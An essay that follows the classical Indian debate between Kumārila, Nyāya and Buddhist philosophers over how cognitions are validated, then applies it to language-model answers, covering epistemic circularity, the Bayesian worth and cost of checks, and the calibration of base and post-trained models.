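Jayanta had already made a more ambitious version of the argument, using the example of a man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver. If the man knew from the outset that his cognition was valid, he could not be deceived, and if he knew that it was invalid, he would not reach for the shell. He must therefore act without knowing which it is, and Jayanta calls this state doubt. Kumārila's follower objects that the man feels no doubt and asks why anyone should posit a doubt that nobody experiences.

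*The Theory of Truth in the Classical Nyāya System* (Shida 2004) shows from the Sanskrit that Jayanta admits the man is not conscious of any doubt. By "doubt" Jayanta means only that the man has not grasped the validity of his cognition. He also agrees that the man is not weighing two possibilities, which doubt in the Mīmāṃsā sense requires. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about the word "doubt", since an unexamined cognition can be undetermined in Jayanta's sense without being doubtful in Kumārila's.

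Jayanta has a stronger argument when he asks his opponent to name a feature by which a person could recognise a valid cognition as soon as it arises. According to Shah, Jayanta rejects vividness and the absence of felt doubt because false cognitions can have both. He also considers freedom from contradiction and agreement with the object, which would be better marks, but nobody can observe them at that moment. Jayanta adds that if there were a visible mark, people would never act on false cognitions and find themselves deceived. Mīmāṃsā has no good reply if it claims that people can tell valid cognitions from invalid ones just by having them. The argument does not affect the weaker claim that people may accept what they have no reason to reject.

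Kataoka notices that Jayanta attacks both claims. In the part of the work presenting Kumārila's position, Kumārila's followers say only that a valid cognition needs nothing else to establish its validity. In refuting them, Jayanta also argues against the stronger claim that a valid cognition establishes its own validity, which they had not explicitly made. His best argument, the demand for a distinguishing mark, works against the stronger claim.

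### What makes a cognition valid and how anyone knows that it is

Jayanta separates three ways a cognition might depend on something else: to become valid, to present its object, and to be established as valid. Both sides agree that once a cognition exists, it needs no further help to present its object. They disagree about the other two.

On the first, Kumārila's followers hold that eyes, light and an object produce a valid cognition unless a defect interferes. Jayanta replies that if error needs a defect, correctness needs a merit. Shah thinks merits are mythical, since a cognition turns out right whenever its causes are free of defects. But he also rejects the conclusion of Kumārila's followers that a cognition as such is valid. In his view, every cognition has either defective or sound causes, so there is no neutral cognition that could be valid by nature.

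For eyesight, the dispute does look like one about words, since "healthy" and "not diseased" describe the same eyes, but testimony is different. If the wind left marks in the sand that happened to spell "the river is to the right", they would have none of the flaws of bad testimony, because no liar or person ignorant of the area wrote them. They would still be no reason to turn right. Testimony seems to need a speaker who knows, and Jayanta was right to count the speaker's knowledge as more than the absence of a fault.

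On the third question, Jayanta holds that a later cognition establishes validity, normally the awareness that one's action has succeeded. Separating this from the first question lets him say that the traveller's sound eyes made his cognition valid in the morning, although he had no proof until he drank in the afternoon. The separation also removes a circularity that had troubled the school. Uddyotakara, who wrote around 600, had faced an opponent who asked which comes first, valid cognition or successful action. Action seems to succeed only if the cognition behind it is valid, yet the cognition counts as valid only once the action has succeeded.

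Uddyotakara answered that the cycle of rebirth has no beginning, so success in earlier lives has already confirmed even a newborn's first cognition. Shida points out that this does not explain how people come to act on errors. In a beginningless series of lives, everyone must sometimes have mistaken shell for silver, so past experience would give reasons for doubt as well as confidence. Jayanta's solution is simpler. A person needs a cognition in order to act, but does not need to have established its validity, so he can act first and find out afterwards whether it was valid.

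Kumārila's followers object that certification then comes too late to be useful. Their opponents answer with the example of a man who hears a sound and cannot tell whether it is a singer or a humming bee. He walks toward it and finds a singer, which settles his doubt. Kumārila's followers reply that he too set out without waiting for confirmation, so the confirmation served no purpose. The opponents also point to a farmer who sows a few seeds in a bowl and plants the field only if they sprout. The test risks a few seeds and guides a decision that risks many more. Kumārila's followers answer that the first cognition and the later ones are on the same footing. This reply misses the point of the comparison, since the first seeds are a useful sample precisely because they are the same kind as the rest.

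Jayanta admits that certification is often pointless in everyday matters, but he thinks it is useful for the Veda, which nobody can test in this life. He argues that experience with medical texts, whose remedies people can try, shows that what a reliable person teaches is valid, and that the same rule certifies the Veda. He insists that people must certify the Veda before acting on it, because its rituals require much money and labour. The reasoning has the right form, since a source's record on claims we can check is some evidence about claims we cannot. But the evidence is weak when the two kinds of claim differ so much, as a physician who is always right about fevers may know nothing about heaven. The argument also needs the premise that a reliable God composed the Veda, which Mīmāṃsā denied.

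### Where checking stops

Requiring a second cognition to certify the first risks the regress described in the previous section. Vātsyāyana responded to an earlier version of this problem, which the Buddhist sceptic Nāgārjuna had raised against all theories of knowledge sources. In a passage translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vātsyāyana says that if grasping a knowledge source led to an infinite series, ordinary life would come to a halt. Yet people do identify their sources, thinking "this I know by perception" or "this I know by testimony", and act on them. The school's founding text compares a knowledge source to a lamp, which lights up other things without anyone first having to light up the lamp, though one can still look at the lamp if there is a reason to.

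A certifying cognition, then, can be used before it has itself been certified. This brings back Kumārila's question of why the first cognition needs support if the second does not. Nyāya can answer that the first needed none either until someone doubted it. We are entitled to trust the second because nobody has a reason to doubt it, and we would lose that entitlement if somebody found one. Dasti describes this as ordinary default trust, which resumes when the doubt is gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the same policy to Gaṅgeśa, who gives certifying cognitions the benefit of the doubt "unless there is a defeater".

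This is a good answer to the regress, and it brings Nyāya very close to Kumārila's rule. The remaining difference is that, for Nyāya, the check gives the traveller a reason to think his sight was sound, whereas before he merely had no reason to think otherwise. He can have this reason without a further reason to trust it, just as he could know about the lake without knowing anything about his eyes.

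Buddhist philosophers tried to find a cognition that needs no further checking. In the *Examination of the Doctrine of Self-Sufficient Validity*, Śāntarakṣita argues that the awareness of successful action is such a cognition. He reasons that the first cognition might be mistaken, but nothing is present that could make this second one mistaken. A person who wanted a result and has it, he says, needs no further corroboration.

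Kamalaśīla, his commentator, defends this with a comparison. We define a seed as the cause of a sprout, and we learn that something is a seed when we see the sprout. Nobody then asks whether the sprout is also a seed. Likewise, a valid cognition is one that leads to a successful result, and it makes no sense to demand that the awareness of that result lead to another. Kamalaśīla also argues that the awareness of the result is aware of itself, needs no further cognition to reveal it, and cannot be mistaken about itself (Kamlashila and Jha).

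Kumārila objects that awareness of success is one more cognition, and his followers support this objection with the example of dreams. A man can dream that he finds water, drinks and is satisfied, although there is no water. Experiences of success can therefore be false, so the opponents have not found a kind of cognition that is immune to error.

Jayanta replies that a waking person has no doubt that he is awake, and that nobody experiences success while awake when the objects are illusory. The Buddhist reply, in Kamlashila and Jha, is that everyone agrees that dreams are illusory throughout, so the test applies only to waking cognitions. Both replies assume that the man can tell whether he is awake or dreaming. Jayanta's reply also fits badly with his earlier challenge to the Mīmāṃsakas to name any feature that marks a cognition as valid when it arises. He dismissed the absence of felt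 doubt then, because false cognitions have it too, yet he now relies on a waking person's absence of doubt.

Jayanta's second defence is that one can examine the causes of the awareness of success, and if one's best efforts reveal no defect, one should stop doubting. He acknowledges taking this rule from Kumārila. His opponent asks why one should not examine the first cognition in this way instead. Shah reports Jayanta's reply that this would hardly show the first cognition to be valid automatically. People act on a cognition and see what happens, rather than stopping to examine it as it arises.

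The objection refutes the claim that success ends all possible doubt. Kamalaśīla does find in self-awareness something that resists error, but only by narrowing the claim. A man who feels his thirst go can hardly be wrong that he feels relief. He could still be wrong that he drank water, or that it was the water he had seen from the hill, because both claims go beyond the feeling.

The objection doesn't show, however, that the second cognition is no better than the first. Whatever might have misled the man on the hill, such as hot air making a distant plain look wet, is very unlikely to mislead him at the shore, where he also has touch and taste to go by. Drinking is therefore good evidence, and would be even if it were sometimes wrong. Kumārila needed the two cognitions to be alike in every way that matters. Both are fallible cognitions, but the second is less likely to be wrong about the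 water.

### Kamalaśīla's seven kinds

The Buddhists did not apply one rule to all cognitions. Steinkellner (1992), in *Early Tibetan Ideas on the Ascertainment of Validity*, translates a verse in which Śāntarakṣita contrasts the two schools. Mīmāṃsā insists that every valid cognition is valid by itself. The Buddhists accept no such restriction, and hold that some cognitions are valid by themselves and others because of something else. Mādhava's verse therefore assigns them a position they did not hold. Śāntarakṣita did not say which cognitions belong on which side. Kamalaśīla supplied a list, the only one of its kind that Steinkellner knows, and the examples here illustrate it:

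| Kind of cognition | Example | Source of validity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (svasaṃvedana) | being aware that one is in pain | itself |
| Yogic cognition (yogijñāna) | what an adept perceives in deep meditation | itself |
| Cognition of successful action (arthakriyājñāna) | feeling one's thirst go | itself |
| Inference (anumāna) | concluding from smoke that there is a fire | itself |
| Trained perception (abhyāsavat pratyakṣa) | a jeweller recognising a familiar stone | itself |
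| Cognition from an injunction (codanājanita jñāna) | learning from the Veda that a sacrifice leads to heaven | something else |
| Perception with causes of error still present | seeing a glimmer that could be a mirage | something else |

Most of the sorting follows the principle that a cognition needs outside support if something could still have made it go wrong. On the Buddhist view, self-awareness and the awareness of success leave no room for error. An inference from smoke to fire counts as valid only if the reasoner has no doubt that the two are connected, which probably explains why Kamalaśīla thinks inference needs no further confirmation. Yogic cognition is harder to justify on this principle, since an outsider cannot tell an adept's insight from a vivid fantasy. Classing injunctions as needing outside support is plainly aimed at Mīmāṃsā. It removes the presumption of validity on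 which Kumārila's defence of the Veda rests, and success in action, the usual confirmation, cannot confirm claims about heaven.

Perception appears twice in the list, once with practice and once without. Kamlashila and Jha explain that a cognition is valid of itself when repetition has removed the grounds for mistake. A novice has to test a stone that an experienced jeweller recognises at a glance. But practice, like the training of a language model, removes the causes of error only if something corrects the mistakes along the way. A dealer who has called glass "ruby" for twenty years, and never had a stone tested, is no better at recognising rubies.

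Jayanta rejected the idea that familiar cognitions are valid by themselves, and attributed it to people "who fancy themselves intelligent". He held that familiarity does not give a cognition a visible mark of validity. Vācaspati, a Nyāya philosopher of the tenth century, came closer to the Buddhists. Shida explains that, for Vācaspati, a person can certify a familiar type of cognition before acting on it, by inferring that it is true because others of its type have repeatedly proved true in practice. With an unfamiliar type, the person has to act first and learn from the result, as farmers sow without knowing whether there will be a drought.

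Kamalaśīla's jeweller and Vācaspati's would behave the same way, and both owe their skill to past tests. The philosophers differ over whether those tests changed the jeweller's perception or gave him a premise for an inference. Vācaspati's version has the advantage of showing where a mistake could enter. A synthetic stone may look like the familiar type without belonging to it, and the jeweller's confidence at first glance would not protect him from that mistake.

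For perceptions that do need support, Kamalaśīla distinguishes validity from certainty. An opponent argues that a doubted perception cannot be valid, any more than a doubtful inference can. Kamalaśīla replies that a perception only has to show a person something he can obtain, not bring him to it. If he later doubts what he saw, the perception has already shown it to him, so the doubt does not make it invalid. A mirage is different because it shows water where there is none. As Kamlashila and Jha put it, a person may have no option but to act on a doubtful cognition, since nobody reaches an end without some means.

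The Buddhists also argued that Kumārila's position reduces to theirs. If a cognition is valid unless something contradicts it or reveals a fault in its source, its validity depends on the absence of both. To be certain that it is valid, one must be aware of this absence, and according to Kamlashila and Jha that awareness is a further cognition, so the certainty comes from outside. Kumārila can reply that accepting a cognition requires only that no defeater has appeared, not that one has noticed this. This reply defends his rule for accepting cognitions but does not explain how someone can know that a cognition is valid. On Keating's reading, Pārthasārathi's own route to that knowledge starts from the continued absence of defeaters. Validity by default therefore needs something outside the cognition to explain how people know that they know, as the Buddhists argued.

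### What still divides the schools

In the forest, followers of the different schools would act much alike. Any of them who sees a lake will walk toward it, and will look again if mist comes down or a companion mentions mirages. No school requires proof before the first step or allows the checking to go on forever.

Kumārila and Nyāya disagree about what the traveller gains by drinking the water. Kumārila holds that his cognition was acceptable from the start and that the drink gives it no additional validity, while Nyāya holds that he has learned something about his cognition that he did not know on the hill. Nyāya's view is better here, because a man who has ten times found water where he saw it has a reason that a newcomer lacks to trust his eyes in that country. Kumārila's rule allows both men to set out, but cannot explain why the first should be more confident.

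The three schools differ most over claims that nobody can test. A Mīmāṃsaka may accept by default that the agnihotra leads to heaven. A follower of Nyāya will perform the same ritual, but first wants to know who taught it and whether that teacher is reliable. A Buddhist who follows Kamalaśīla will say that the injunction to perform it needs outside support, and will find none.

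## Carrying the debate over to models: when a check counts as evidence

Anyone can look up the date of an eclipse, unlike the claim that a sacrifice leads to heaven, which nobody can test. The woman who asked a model about Luxor is therefore in much the same position as the traveller who sees a lake, and most of the classical terms have a counterpart in her case.

| Classical debate | Language model |
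|---|---|
| A cognition: seeing a lake | An answer: "2 August 2027" |
| A defeater that contradicts the cognition: a nearer view reveals a glade | A detected error: an almanac gives another date |
| A flaw in the source: diseased eyes | A known weakness: models of this kind often confuse eclipse dates |
| Successful action: a drink at the lake | Passing a test: a program that computes the Moon's path puts its shadow over Luxor that day |

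As in the classical cases, the woman learns more from a detected error than from a known weakness, because a known weakness doesn't show whether this answer is wrong. Passing a test, like successful action, can be a matter of luck. Software may pass every test its author wrote because none of them runs the faulty line, much as a man fooled by a mirage may happen to find a spring.

### A model's answer as testimony

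Unlike the traveller, who acts on his own cognition, the woman acts on a sentence that something else produced, so for her the answer is testimony. Reading it does give her a cognition of her own, which Kumārila would let her accept until a defeater turned up. But a model's answer has no obvious speaker with the knowledge and trustworthiness on which, as Keating notes, testimony usually rests. People who knew the date wrote some of the training text, but none of them wrote this answer. Still, training on what people wrote makes a right date far more likely than chance would, so the answer is also unlike marks that the wind leaves in the sand. Her trust has to rest on how often the process gets such dates right, as trust in an instrument does.

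Philosophers disagree about whether someone needs evidence that a source is reliable before she may believe its answer. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, calls those who say no "credulists" and those who say yes "incredulists", and defends a version of the incredulists' view. Someone who believes whatever a source tells her treats it as a guide to the truth. If she has no reason to think it is one, she is treating the source in a way that conflicts with her own opinion of it. The dispute matters less for language models than for strangers in the street, because most users have caught a model in a mistake, and even a credulist would count that as a reason for care.

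The model's own entitlement, if it has any, is a separate matter. Suppose a model has something like beliefs and may rely on them by default, as people rely on memory. A man who clearly remembers locking his front door may go to bed without checking it, but his wife, who knows how often he forgets, should check. Similarly, validity by default could hold for a model's internal states without giving a reader any reason to accept what it writes.

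The reader also can't get a closer look that would expose a mistake. Kumārila thought that corrections usually arrive without effort, and they do for someone walking toward what looks like a lake. But a wrong date looks the same however long the reader studies it. Unless she consults another source, she may not learn of the mistake until she is in Luxor and no eclipse occurs. The absence of a defeater by the time she books her trip is therefore only weak evidence that the date is right.

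### Sources that vouch for themselves

She could ask the model whether it is reliable about eclipses. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he would say yes either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets Reid's remark beside a less obvious case, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. A driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable. She reasons as follows:

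1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So on this occasion the gauge was right.

Roxanne does the same on many other days, whatever the gauge reads, and concludes that it is always right. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used the case to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her generalising from many cases are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that she now knows her gauge is reliable, which Vogel thought absurd.

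Stewart Cohen argued that the problem is much wider, because any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable seems to make it too easy to learn that it is. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his own colour vision. Someone across the room holds up cards, and he judges the colour of each by looking at it, then notes that the card has the colour it appears to have. He knows before the first card that every verdict will be favourable, so he learns almost nothing from the results. He allows one small exception, which is that the colours might have flickered or changed, and the fact that they didn't is some evidence in favour of his eyes, though a man to whom red things always look green would pass the same test.

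Kumārila's rule lets Roxanne accept each reading by default, so it may seem open to the same complaint. But he also denied that later agreement adds any validity to a cognition. This seemed wrong for the traveller, who learns something by drinking, but it is right for Roxanne, because her second belief about the tank comes from the same gauge as the reading it is supposed to confirm.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum explains the fault with an old principle that an investigation which cannot count against a conclusion cannot count in its favour. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if someone who lacks justification for a claim knows in advance that the investigation will give her justification for the claim if it is true, and no justification against it if it is false. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories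 of his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are all true, because he would have heard convincing stories either way. Roxanne could instead have put a dipstick in the tank, which might have given a different reading from the gauge. Titelbaum complains that philosophers who recommend such independent checks seldom explain what makes them independent.

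### When circularity is unavoidable

William Alston, who gave epistemic circularity its name, thought it less damaging than it appears. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gives the example of someone trying to confirm that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. He can look for himself or ask another person to look. He can also install a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photographs. Every argument that the senses are reliable uses the senses at some point. Alston calls a source "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability draws premises from that source. He thinks it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too.

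The conclusion of an argument of this kind is not among its premises, so the argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense. The person takes the conclusion for granted only in practice, by trusting what she sees. Alston argues that if perceptual beliefs are justified whenever nothing counts against them, she can still be justified in believing the premises and can use them to justify the conclusion. To those who demand that she first have a justified belief in perception's reliability, he replies with much the same regress argument as Kumārila's. We have to stop somewhere, and "if at some point, why not at the outset?" *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) similarly asks why a legitimate method should not certify its own legitimacy.

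Alston admitted that an argument of this kind cannot rationally persuade someone who truly doubts the source, because that person will doubt the premises too. He also admitted that anyone who insists on justifying every premise she uses will soon end up assuming what she set out to prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later added that crystal-ball gazing, if reliable, could establish its own reliability in the same way, so the argument does not help us tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* concludes that accepting such arguments has worse consequences than even Alston thought.

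Alston's defence does not cover language models. It excuses circularity where nothing else is available, and a model is not a basic source for the woman, who can consult almanacs, astronomers and programs that compute eclipses, just as Roxanne can use a dipstick. She must trust her eyes when she reads the almanac and her reasoning when she compares the dates, but Alston's argument entitles her to do that. If she already has grounds to suspect the model, its own output cannot remove them, because they apply to that output too. A model without tools may depend on its own processing as people depend on perception, with no independent way to check it. That might excuse the model's reliance on itself, but it does not give the woman a reason to trust the model.

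Wittgenstein compared checking one memory against another, when neither has any outside test, to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. A second copy can show whether a word was smudged in the first, but not whether the reporter was wrong. Similarly, asking a model the same question again may remove a slip that came from the random choice of tokens, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if training has consistently instilled an error, every sample will reproduce it. They conclude that self-checks measure a model's internal states and not whether its answers are true. This is too strong if it means that self-checks can never be evidence of truth. A fuel gauge measures the position of a float, which is good evidence of how much fuel is in the tank when the two correspond closely. How strongly a self-check supports an answer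 likewise depends on how closely the model's internal states correspond to the truth of its answers.

### What a check is worth

A puzzle that Barnett uses shows when a check counts as evidence. Raymond visits an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" and hears "Yes". If the three types are equally common, six islanders would include two of each. Both knights and both knaves would say yes, as would one of the fools on average. Two of the five who say yes are knights, so the chance that Raymond has met a knight rises only from 33% to 40%. If he had asked whether two and two make four, the knaves would have said no, and two of the three who said yes would have been knights, or 67%. The second question is better because fewer islanders who are not knights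 give the knight's answer.

The same reasoning applies to any check that accepts or rejects answers. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the check, a the share of right answers it accepts, and w the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then p × a of all answers are right and accepted, and (1 − p) × w are wrong and accepted. Dividing the right accepted answers by all accepted answers gives Bayes' rule for this case:

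chance that an accepted answer is right = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × w)

It is often easier to work with odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (a ÷ w)

A check's value as evidence depends on how much more often it accepts right answers than wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, two checks each assess the same 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Both accept 95% of the right answers, but the lenient check accepts 60% of the wrong ones and the strict check only 10%.

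| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 200 | 120 | 20 |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 86% | 97% |
| Chance that a rejected answer is right | 33% | 18% |

Accepting 95% of right answers does not by itself make a check informative. A check that accepts 95% of all answers, right or wrong, does the same and leaves the chance that an accepted answer is right at 80%. The lenient check is only slightly better, reducing the share of wrong answers from one in five before the check to about one in seven among those it accepts.

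Titelbaum's principle follows from the same arithmetic. The lenient check accepts 88% of all answers, which then have an 86% chance of being right, and rejects 12%, which have a 33% chance. Weighted by those shares, the average is 80%, the same as before the check. Acceptance can therefore raise the chance that an answer is right only if rejection is possible and would lower it. Roxanne's procedure accepts every reading, right or wrong, so a and w are both 100% and the odds never change. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) argues that Bayesian tools can solve some of the most pressing problems for reliabilism, and bootstrapping seems a good problem to apply them to.

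The formula doesn't require the check to come from a different source. If a model accepts its own right answers more often than its own wrong ones, its acceptance is evidence. Asking the model can't establish whether it does this. Someone has to measure a and w on a set of answers that have been sorted into right and wrong by other means. The measured rates apply only to the kind of question in that set, so a check that works well on school arithmetic may still accept nearly every wrong eclipse date.

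### Why a repeated check adds nothing

Suppose the woman runs another check with the lenient rates on the answers that passed. If its errors are unrelated to those of the earlier check, it accepts 95% of the 760 right answers and 60% of the 120 wrong ones. That leaves 722 right and 72 wrong, so an answer that passes both checks has a 91% chance of being right.

Now suppose the added check makes exactly the same errors. It accepts all 880 answers again, so the chance stays at 86%. The formula gives the same result as long as a and w describe the answers that reach the added check. The check accepts all of these, right or wrong, so it multiplies the odds by 1. Ten more such checks would also leave the odds unchanged.

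This also supplies the meaning of "independent" that Titelbaum missed. An added check has to be able to reject wrong answers that the earlier check accepted. It need not disagree with the earlier check often, since two good checks will agree on most answers because both are mostly right. Most real pairs of checks fall between the extremes. If the added check accepts 99% of the surviving right answers and 90% of the surviving wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right rises only to about 87%.

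Repeating a check can mislead someone who takes the repeats for independent confirmation. A person who counts five acceptances by the same lenient check as separate evidence will multiply the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.6 five times and arrive at more than 97% confidence. The strict check would justify that much confidence, but one in seven answers accepted by the lenient check is still wrong.

### When a check is worth its cost

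A check can be informative and still not be worth running. Whether it is depends on six quantities:

- e, the chance that the answer is wrong;
- d, the detection rate, or the share of wrong answers the check rejects (1 − w);
- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches;
- f, the share of right answers the check rejects (1 − a);
- R, the cost of rejecting a right answer;
- C, the cost of running the check.

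Without the check, the expected loss is e × L. With it, the expected loss is C, plus e × (1 − d) × L for errors that slip through, plus (1 − e) × f × R for false alarms. The check is worth running if the total is lower with it than without it, which is to say if

e × d × L > C + (1 − e) × f × R

If catching an error creates extra work, such as finding the right date, that work is subtracted from L. The rule also assumes that the person will act on the check's result. If the woman plans to book regardless, the check can't save her anything.

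Suppose she is about to pay $3,000 for a trip that she cannot cancel and that would be worthless to her on the wrong date. There is a 20% chance that the date is wrong. If a check wrongly rejects the right date, she loses about $100, because she spends an evening looking into it while the fare goes up. The lenient check detects 40% of errors, so it saves her 0.2 × 0.4 × $3,000 = $240 on average. False alarms cost her an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × $100 = $4, so the check is worth $236 to her. The strict check detects 90% of errors and is worth $540 − $4 = $536.

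If the lenient check is asking the model for a second opinion and the strict check is spending ten minutes with an almanac, she should use the almanac, even if the model has already confirmed the date. After the model confirms it, the chance of error is about 13.6%, and checking the almanac is still worth about $364 if its errors are unrelated to the model's. Asking the model again is worth nothing if it would repeat its errors.

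Even a free check can lose money. If the model were wrong about such dates only once in a thousand times, the lenient check would save $1.20 on average and cost about $5 in false alarms. With these stakes, the check saves money only if the chance of error is above about 0.4%. This gives some support to Kumārila's advice not to look for faults without a reason, at least where the source is very good or little depends on it. A large L justifies more checking, which supports Jayanta's view that people should certify the Veda before spending heavily on its rituals. But a check that detects nothing, such as reading another copy of the same newspaper, isn't worth doing however high the stakes are.

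### A model trained to reason in Nyāya steps

*Pramana* (Sathish, 2026) applies the classical debate to language models more literally, by training them to check their reasoning in a form adapted from Nyāya. The steps, in order, are stating what is in doubt, naming the knowledge sources to be used, giving a five-part argument, testing the conclusion by supposing the opposite, looking for fallacies, and stating whether the result is established or only a hypothesis. Sathish trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 55 logic problems worked out this way, and a smaller model on 20.

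The paper's main result is that the larger model answered all ten test problems correctly, though only four of its answers followed the required format. Other figures in the paper do not match that score. In a direct comparison, the larger model scored 40% both before and after the training, although a length limit cut off the outputs in that test. A breakdown by type of problem also adds up to four right answers out of ten. The smaller model improved from 0% to 20% in the direct comparison, but it is hard to conclude much from so few problems. The results do not show that Nyāya-structured training made the larger model reason better.

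The search for fallacies was among the steps the larger model most often left out. When the model does include it, the same model writes both the argument and the criticism, so the search is still a self-check. Its value depends on how often it faults bad arguments but not good ones. Sathish's software can also pass some logic problems to Z3, a program that mechanically tests whether a set of statements is consistent. Z3 does not share the model's training, so it can reject a conclusion that the model would accept every time.

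## Confidence taken from a model's probabilities and repeated answers

Z3 can check a logic puzzle, but few of the questions people ask a model are in a form Z3 can process. For the rest, the easiest evidence to get about an answer is the model's own token probabilities, its answers when asked again, and its stated confidence.

### Why predicting text produces calibrated probabilities

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, which produces a base model, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and a program adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The program does this by reducing the loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0.36 for a token given a probability of 70%, and 1.20 for one given 30%.

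This loss penalises bad calibration. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on many two-answer questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 1.20, or about 0.70. If it assigned 60% instead, the average would be 0.67. Training changes the model to reduce the loss, and lowering every such 70% to 60% is an easy change to find, so a well-trained base model should have few of these errors left.

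*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For any way of sorting a model's answers into groups, such as by meaning, the model's confidence in its top group is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for raising or lowering that confidence would reduce the loss. The proof does not show that training finds all the easy improvements, though this is a plausible assumption with partial theoretical support.

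Whole answers are also harder to adjust than single tokens. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin differently, so to make all of them less likely, a model has to shift its probabilities from the first token, before it has written any of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that confidence in meanings would be calibrated only if the model could easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers would be distributed. It would not need to predict which answer was right.

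To test this, they used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The questions came from two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 responses and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the 50 responses as the model's confidence.

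Nearly all the base models, including ones with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on the questions it gets wrong. In a further test on grade-school maths, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question. This worked best for the models that were best calibrated, as the theory predicts.

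### What later training and written reasoning change

Most people never use a base model, only one that developers have post-trained to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people want. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of post-training making calibration worse. On multiple-choice exam questions, the probabilities that the pre-trained GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, the match was much worse.

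Nakkiran and colleagues found similar damage with open-ended questions, where many post-trained models were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The model was fairly well calibrated after being trained to imitate example responses, which uses the same kind of loss as pre-training. It became badly calibrated after a further stage of direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

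A simple example shows why training for reward can have this effect. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore favours the second model, and anyone who samples that model 50 times will get the same answer every time, even though it has only a 60% chance of being right.

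*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a way to use the base model's better calibration to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing either model's weights. It also warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

When a model works through a maths problem step by step, it usually cannot predict its final answer from the question alone, so the theory no longer gives a reason to expect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on maths. On the grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder set, so a developer who raised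 their confidence to fit the easy problems would make them more overconfident on the hard ones.

### Likely text and true claims

A calibrated base model has learned how often certain text follows other text, so its probabilities match the truth only as far as the text does. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier mathematical treatment of hallucination, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no separate notion of truth. A hallucination ordinarily means a plausible falsehood that a model asserts, but in their framework a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from it counts as a hallucination, and a mistake in it counts as a fact.

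The difference matters most for popular misconceptions, which TruthfulQA tests. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect even base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, because its questions do not resemble the models' training text. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the pre-trained GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than the older GPT-3.5, and post-training brought a large improvement. OpenAI had not checked whether the questions had leaked into the post-training data. If the improvement is real, post-training made GPT-4 less likely to repeat misconceptions, even though it damaged the model's calibration on exam questions.

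### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that correcting every mistake in the training text would not be enough to prevent errors. They compare generating a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid, and prove that, for a calibrated model, generating is at least as hard as judging, in a sense they define exactly.

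Take all the plausible answers to a question, some of them valid and the rest errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid answers drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random. To use the language model as a judge, count it as accepting an item if it gives that item a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then:

share of generated answers that are errors ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of errors) − δ

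Here δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the items it accepts with how often those items occur in the training text.

The bound comes from two kinds of misjudgement. The model accepts an error only if it assigns that error more than the threshold probability, so it generates the error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. It rejects valid answers when it assigns each of them very little probability. A calibrated model still assigns answers below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The few valid answers below the threshold can account for only a little of that total, so most of it goes to errors.

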